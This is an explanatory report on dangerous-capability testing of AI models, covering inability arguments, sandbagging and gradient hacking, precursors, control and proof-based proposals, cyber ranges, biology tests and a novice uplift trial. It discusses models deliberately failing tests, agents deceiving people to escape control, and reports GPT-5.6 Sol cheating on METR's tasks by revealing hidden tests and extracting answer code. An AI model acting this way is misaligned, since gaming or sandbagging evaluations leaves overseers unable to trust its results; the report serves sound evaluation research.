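A test would have to catch about 99.8% of able models to get from 30% down to the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. No tester can currently claim a rate close to that, partly because nobody finds out which of the models that failed were really able. Researchers can hide an ability in a model and measure how often a test recovers it, but this only covers abilities they already knew about.

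The five premises affect the result through c. If each has a 95% chance of holding, and they hold or fail independently, there is only about a 77% chance that all five hold. If the failure of any one premise would let an able model through, the test catches about 77% of able models.

Further tests help if they fail for different reasons. Two such tests that each catch 80% of able models would together miss only 4%, which would bring the 30% down to about 1.7%. If both rely on the same weak scaffolding, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second will add little.

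The rows of the table matter as much as the columns. In 2020 almost nobody would have given even a 1% chance that a language model could break into a defended network, so even a mediocre test could support a confident conclusion. As models improve, the starting probability rises, and the same failing score on the same test supports a much less confident conclusion.

### Whether failing is good evidence of safety

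Righetti (2024) wrote in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that "If an AI fails, it's probably safe," but that if it succeeds, it is still unclear whether it is dangerous. This looks like the reverse of Barnett and Thiergart's view that only success is conclusive.

The two views are compatible because they concern different steps of the argument. Righetti compares the difficulty of the test with that of the crime. A virology quiz is much easier than making a virus, so a model that can't pass it is very unlikely to be able to coach a terrorist through the work. A model that passes might still be no use to a beginner, who may not know which questions to ask and may make practical mistakes, such as contaminating the pipette, even when following good advice.

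Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score on the quiz does not establish that the model could not have passed it. Righetti's inference therefore holds only if the test is easier than the crime and the failure reflects the model's real ability.

Righetti applied much the same standard to OpenAI's o1-preview later that year, in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a CBRN weapon, because the work takes hands-on laboratory skill. It based this conclusion on three multiple-choice tests. For each test, Righetti asked whether passing it was clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether the model had clearly failed.

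ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find what is wrong with a written laboratory procedure. This is probably easier than coaching a beginner, so a clear failure would have been reassuring. But the final model scored 81%, compared with about 79% for human experts with web access. On a test of obscure practical details, a nearly finished version of the model scored 69%. OpenAI did not publish an expert score for that test, so readers could not tell whether 69% was poor or excellent.

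The model did fall short on Cloning Scenarios, which asks about complicated experiments with DNA. It got 39%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and expert performance (60%). But the test is meant to show whether a model can help professional biologists with new research, and some weapons require no such experiments. A model could therefore fail it and still be useful to a terrorist. The model did not clearly fail any test that was clearly easier than the crime.

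This standard is fair but difficult to keep meeting. In August 2024, Righetti described AI systems as well below the level of a PhD researcher at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and OpenAI released o1-preview the following month.

Passing the tests does not settle the matter either, so the decision also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast Righetti with two advocates of stricter rules, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Righetti assumes that decision-makers will need to be convinced that a model is dangerous before they accept costly measures such as a pause. He therefore wants much harder tests, such as a trial in which novices try to make a fairly harmless virus with an AI mentor. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". If there were an 8% chance that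 the model had the dangerous capability, the developer could release it under Righetti's assumption but not under theirs. Scholefield and colleagues also quote AISI's view that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

### Whom the testers have to beat

Barnett and Thiergart think the inability argument could work, in principle, for human misuse, though they reject it in some other cases. For misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that attackers could draw out of the model, because attackers can't use the rest. Testers can realistically outdo amateurs at this, but outdoing a government is much harder. A government may have little use for a model that is worse at the job than its own staff, unless the model is cheap enough to carry out thousands of mediocre attacks at once.

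A model that pursues harmful aims without human direction doesn't depend on anybody's prompts or scaffolding to draw out its abilities, so testers have to get as much out of those abilities as the model itself could. They can't use a human opponent's skill as the standard, and nobody knows how close they have come to what the model could do.

The other premises also weaken. Such a model might notice a way in that no human has thought of, and *Declare and Justify* adds that it might not need the skills the proxy tasks measure. The model could also fail those tasks deliberately, which is called sandbagging.

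How well a test stands up to sandbagging depends on how the testers elicit the ability:

- **Prompting alone** offers little protection, because a model that recognises the test can give whatever answer makes it look weak.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, does better. But a model that never attempts the task properly never earns the reward, so the training has no success to build on.
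- **Training on worked examples** avoids this difficulty, because the testers supply the successful attempts. To resist it, a model would have to influence how the training changes its own weights, which is called gradient hacking and probably requires a very detailed understanding of its own training.

The last of these should therefore remain reliable for longest, but it works only for tasks that people can demonstrate. Testers can train a model on known kinds of software flaw but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, they can't produce examples of a kind that only the model could discover. This sort of test also provides no information about propensity. If testers train a model to break into networks and it succeeds, they still don't know whether it would have tried to do so without that training.

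The timing also differs. A developer who finds an ability that criminals could misuse can still decide not to release the model, provided the weights are secure. A model with harmful aims of its own could do damage inside the company, during training or while staff are using it, so a test of the finished model could come too late.

### Early warnings and safety margins

Developers try to address this by testing for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model will very likely be able to write ordinary programs before it can write programs with a well-hidden back door. *Declare and Justify* describes developers working out which abilities would come first and building proxy tasks for them. If a model passes, they stop development or release until they have stronger precautions in place. As long as the model shows none of the precursors, they treat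 a certain amount of further training as safe.

The method requires the precursor to appear before the dangerous ability, and developers to test often enough to catch it in between. Suppose the precursor appears when a developer has used 10 units of computing power, and the dangerous ability appears at 30. A developer who tests at 8, 16 and 32 units finds the precursor at 16, before the dangerous ability appears. A developer who tests only at 8 and 32 finds neither ability at 8 and both at 32.

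More frequent testing does not help if there is no gap between the arrival of the two abilities. They may arrive together because of a common cause, such as a general improvement in planning. Better scaffolding could also bring out both in a model without further training. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may be able to pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every component of an attack could be closer to being able to carry out the whole attack than its scores suggest. They consider the assumption of a reliable gap unjustified, because nobody has a good method for predicting the order in which abilities appear.

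A safety margin is a more general precaution against mistakes of this kind. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how far it is from being able to do the full version. For example, a model that can exploit a flaw only when somebody tells it where to look is a long way from attacking a real company unaided. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with a set amount of computing power, around a tenth of what the original training used. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case.

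Safety margins can be thin in practice. Anthropic's Claude 3 did not trigger any of the company's hard tests for CBRN weapons, but Righetti reports that Anthropic saw a 30% chance of it triggering at least one within three months. Publishing this forecast was good practice, and OpenAI's report on o1-preview had nothing comparable. The forecast also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date, even without further training.

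A lower threshold gives more protection against poor elicitation, and Goemans and colleagues recommend it to account for attackers who have secret data or tricks. But the model will then reach the threshold when it may still be harmless. A developer who has to delay a profitable release will reasonably object that passing an easy test does not prove the model is dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as strong when the margin is large but expect it to stop working as models become more useful. A system able to do half of all intellectual work in a large economy, measured by value, would probably also be able to earn money and copy itself across the internet. By early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on such tests, was predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to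 break*. The next argument is control, in which developers assume that the model is able and test whether their countermeasures would stop it. In the multiplication, P(able) is then close to one, so the risk is about equal to the other factor, which the developer had hoped not to have to measure.

### Proposals that do not rest on a failed test

In other industries, a safety case requires more than the builder looking for faults and finding none. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test the effect of a bird strike, but as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to gather evidence in the same way, from the start of development until they retire the system. This evidence would include decisions about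 training data that limit what a model learns about weapons.

This would make developers less dependent on a single round of tests before release. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because an engineer chooses the shape of a wing and can calculate the lift, while the closest developers come to designing a language model's skills is filtering its training data.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, go much further and conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. They also want governments to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such an agent may do better at its goal if nobody can interfere, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently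 capable agent. The agent has every reason to behave well and wait if the test gives it no real opportunity to take control, and giving it a real opportunity makes the test itself dangerous.

The argument is mainly about propensity, so it does not undermine a finding that a weaker agent is unable to do harm. If anything, it makes that finding more important, because the ban would apply only above some level of capability, and someone has to determine that level. Testing an agent after building it would defeat the purpose of the ban.

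The obvious substitute is the amount of computing power used in training, which regulators can measure beforehand. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some would also ban training above a higher threshold. Any such threshold needs frequent revision, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power.

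Supporters of control arguments could reply that a capable agent need not be free to act. Clymer and colleagues describe monitoring and isolation measures that might contain a model that could do great harm without them. To answer Cohen and colleagues, these measures have to work against an agent that is trying to get around them, and the developer has to show that they do without running a test that is itself too dangerous.

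A different response is to ask for proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. They combine a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states what must not happen, and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For software that controls a drug pump, the world model might describe how doses affect the amount of the drug in a patient's blood, and the specification might set a maximum amount. The verifier would then prove that the amount never exceeds this maximum, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it does.

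If this worked, it would provide the upper bound that tests cannot, because a proof covers every input the world model allows, including those no tester would have thought of. The developer would also not need to show that the system is weak, so the guarantee could still hold after increases in ability that would invalidate an inability argument.

The main difficulty is the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible, though they do not require a complete description of the world. That is feasible for a pump, but the world model for a general assistant would have to cover what millions of users, including criminals, might do with the answers. The guarantee does not cover harms that the world model omits, just as a test does not cover routes that the testers did not list. A guarantee does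 have the advantage of stating its assumptions in a form that others can check.

Goemans and colleagues decided against a numerical limit on risk even for their much more modest cyber argument, because they thought it would imply a precision that nobody can yet achieve. Barnett and Thiergart say that researchers do not understand AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety, and admit that they have no adequate alternative. For now they recommend that developers keep running capability tests, let outside auditors repeat them with the same access, and set limits far lower than reliable tests would require.

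## Automated tests of dangerous tasks

In an automated test, a program gives the model a task, records what it does and scores the outcome. The test needs no human participants, so testers can repeat it on every new version for little more than the cost of computing time. In 2024 such tests mostly produced the low scores that an inability argument requires. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation (copying themselves and gathering resources) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. By the end of 2026, the strongest models were passing much harder tests.

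### Question sets and agentic tests

Most automated tests are either question sets or agentic tests. A question set is an exam with an answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, some with images. Each question takes little compute to run, so a set can include hundreds, and the average score varies little from one run to the next. The score measures what a model knows and how well it reasons about a problem that someone else has described, but the model does not have to act on its answer.

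An agentic test gives the model tools and a goal, and scores what it achieves, as in the practice office network described earlier. AISI runs agentic cyber tests on two scales. Its 96 narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to do them, from a technical background with little security experience to expertise built over more than ten years in the field.

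The larger tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. Unlike a narrow task, a range can show whether a model can keep to a plan over dozens of steps, but it is harder to tell why a model failed on a range. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of one attack and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to sustain such a long piece of work. AISI says the record of the model's progress does not show which.

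### Biology scores

Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology filters off scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio puts the expert baseline at 21.6%.

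A model can sometimes get a question right without knowing the biology, for instance by noticing a pattern in how the answers are written. SecureBio also used a second edition of the test that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this edition too, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. If a model mostly refuses the most hazardous questions, its score gives little information about how well it could have answered them.

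Progress has also been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model did not show a distinct jump in biology ability.

Agentic biology tests have the model carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In one of SecureBio's tests, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published baselines in some cases. In another test, the agent tries to get a DNA order past the screening software that manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences. The same version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, a little below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

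Developers are also looking for questions whose answers a model cannot have read during training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for the test from seven academics. This is a small sample, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

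### Cyber scores

The change has been largest in cyber-security. At the end of 2023, models succeeded at under 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, meant for people with one to three years' experience. Two years later they succeeded about half the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports.

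AISI's first large range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

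Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which AISI built to test attacks on the systems that control industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the network's ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack those control systems. A later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

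AISI had planted flaws in both ranges for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The models started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the stored form of the administrator's password for the research network.

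Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

The two Astra models devised their own attacks by forming hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

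### Self-replication

Letting a model try to copy itself across the internet would be a dangerous way to test whether it can, so AISI tests the component skills separately in controlled settings. These skills include obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights onto another machine. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% two years later. Computer Weekly notes that AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions, and that none of the models showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

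A model's average success rate across the components of a task is a poor guide to whether it can complete the whole task. Suppose replication had four stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time. If success at one stage did not affect the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A model that succeeded 80% of the time at three stages and never at the fourth would have the same 60% average, but it could not replicate. The success rate at the hardest stage is therefore the most useful number for an inability argument.

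### How much ten runs can tell

Agentic tests are long and fairly expensive, so testers often run each one only about ten times. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so the share of these runs that succeed is a rough estimate of the model's true success rate (the share that would succeed over a very large number of runs).

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 7% or as high as 65%, the limits of the usual 95% interval. At a true rate of 7%, the model would have about a one-in-forty chance of succeeding three or more times, and at 65% it would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For a model that never succeeds in ten attempts, the calculation used earlier for 3,000 refusals in a row gives an upper limit of about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. The table applies the same methods to AISI's results.

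| Model | Range | Complete attacks | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
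| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | at least 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | at least 78% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was better on this range. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which is some further evidence that it was better.

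The upper limit on the success rate of a model that never succeeds in testing matters most for an inability argument, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 26%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 20 attempts would cost about $1,700. To bring the upper limit below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost around $25,000, an amount a government or a large developer could easily afford.

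Recording how many steps a model completes, as well as whether it finishes, can reduce the uncertainty with fewer runs. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average, so a true success rate as high as 26% is less plausible than it would be if we knew only the number of failures.

These intervals also account only for random variation between runs. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were on the Zero Energy network, so they show that it can beat that network reliably, but not how often it would beat others. To measure that, testers need many networks, and a good one takes months to build.

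A failure also shows only that the model could not do the task within the budget the testers allowed. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Separate experiments examine how much ability a test can miss for this and other reasons.

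### Tests that become too easy

A test cannot show which model is stronger if every model fails or every model passes. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum.

AISI's narrow tasks had almost reached this point by May 2026. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their time horizons accurately. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time.

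AISI could calculate a horizon for these models only because it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, their success rates were too high for the calculation to work. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI says that it understates what the models can do. A developer who used the same figures as evidence that a model lacks a capability would be relying on a limit that attackers don't have to follow.

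Making the tests harder helps only for a short time. Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

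Results on the Zero Energy range also gave little warning of how well the next model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. A developer who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could not have told whether the next model would get slightly further or solve the range completely.

A graded set of tasks does better at this. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has a suite called FrontierCyber with 226 challenges that use real systems, sorted by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The older model had already shown some of the relevant ability, and the newer one still had plenty of room to improve.

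A test can stop supporting an inability argument long before it is saturated. The best models still get almost two-fifths of the Virology Capabilities Test wrong, so it can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. But in 2025, o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Since then, developers have not been able to use the test as evidence that their best models know too little virology to be dangerous.

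### What the tasks leave out

Every proxy task leaves out some of the difficulty of the real crime. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy added endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for malicious activity and blocks it, but no person or AI system watched the alerts, cut off infected machines or changed passwords.

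The difference matters because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours. In that time a security team might notice and remove an intruder, or might notice nothing until the research data was gone. None of these three ranges can show which is more likely. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents.

Zero Energy was also easier than a real network in other ways, some of them unintended. AISI switched off a Windows security feature that helps protect stored passwords because the feature did not work well inside the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models pretend that their connections came from inside the network. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so AISI describes them as starting from "assumed compromise". The next version will test attacks from outside and inside the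 network separately.

Other omissions probably made the range harder. It had no employees to fool with phishing emails and no forgotten old servers, both of which real attackers regularly exploit. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Testers therefore can't assume that a proxy task is always easier than the real one, even though an inability argument depends on its being easier.

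Biology tests leave out most of the physical work. A model can explain exactly how to grow a virus, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and keep the cells alive. Much of this work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

Some newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. Turner describes a simulated one by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design checks on the results. This tests planning as well as knowledge. But a simulated experiment can go wrong only in ways its programmers thought of, and a harmless organism may be easier to work with than a dangerous one.

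### Cheating

A score is hard to interpret if the model got it by breaking the rules of the test. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

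The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given; METR's tasks cannot measure this reliably |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

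METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Those other scores came from OpenAI, so METR's independent assessment relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR published it, though METR says OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review did not change METR's conclusions.

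The cheating may have been evidence of a dangerous capability, because getting hidden code out of a test environment takes some of the same skills as getting data out of a company. An attempt that scores zero for programming could therefore still matter to somebody testing for cyber-offence. The cheating also provides some information about propensity, although METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions may affect how often models cheat.

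Cheating is especially hard to separate from success in a hacking test, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill. When the Astra models exploited the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, AISI counted the runs and disclosed the mistake. That seems reasonable, because real networks have misconfigured routers too. But testers who keep such runs should also report which steps the model had to complete without help from the mistake.

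### What a passed test supports

Passing a proxy task shows that a model can do that task under the test conditions. Any claim about real harm needs further evidence about whatever the task left out.

After The Last Ones, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. Zero Energy supports a stronger claim, that both Astra models can break into a hardened simulated network without a known route. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's judgement that the two models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

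In a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve on them.

Tests that the strongest models pass can still help estimate when other models will gain the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh used a similar estimate to predict that open models will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Anyone would then be able to use those abilities without a developer's filters or monitoring. The forecast is based on a few models, and AISI warned in July that the earlier gap may not predict how quickly open models will catch up with the latest jumps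 in ability.

Testers can also give the same tasks to a model with its safeguards on. When SecureBio ran its DNA-screening test on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused every request in the same test. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. The test could no longer show that the model was unable to help, but it had revealed a missing safeguard before release.

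In biology, a high score on an automated test is evidence of what the model knows or can do on a computer. Testing whether a novice would get further in a real laboratory with the model's help requires trials with human participants.

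## Trials with human participants

Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A high score on a question set does not guarantee uplift, because a beginner may be unable to use the information the model can provide.

Measuring uplift requires a control group. Suppose 30 out of 100 beginners manage to grow cells in a laboratory with a model's help. If 28 of them would have managed with a search engine and some videos, the model has added very little. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore compares the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because otherwise the keenest participants might all choose the model and do better only because they were keener.

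A developer that runs a trial also has a different claim to show, that a person is hardly more likely to succeed with the model than without it. It no longer has to show that the model lacks the knowledge, which is hard to maintain when models outscore virologists.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial with novices so far. Righetti, a senior author, had called in 2024 for such a trial. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

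The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The 76 in the control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

There were five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", a proxy for making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

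Four people in the model group and five in the control group completed the core sequence. The table gives the success rates. The rates for liquid measurement, DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement were calculated for this report from the ratios and differences between the groups that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
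|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens the evidence from this one significant result.

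Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four. The result still suggests that models helped people to get started.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a moderate hindrance and a large help, and about an 86% probability that access makes success more likely.

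### Why the null result is not proof of safety

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists, at 80%. If the model doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%, the formula gives about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. That test would need about 280 people per group, but their groups had 76 and 77.

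The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

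The nine successes provide some evidence. Assuming the groups were the same size, the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the model group is about 25% if models made no difference and about 10% if they doubled the success rate. The result is about 2.4 times as likely under "no effect" as under "doubling". Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give doubling about a 29% chance, which is down from 50% but far from negligible.

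The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in the core sequence runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That excludes both the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain (from 12% to 27%) that a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

The novices in this trial had OpenAI's o3 and several comparable models for eight weeks, and still mostly failed. That model had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial therefore counts against the more alarming interpretations of question-set scores, such as the idea that any beginner with a subscription now has expert help in virology.

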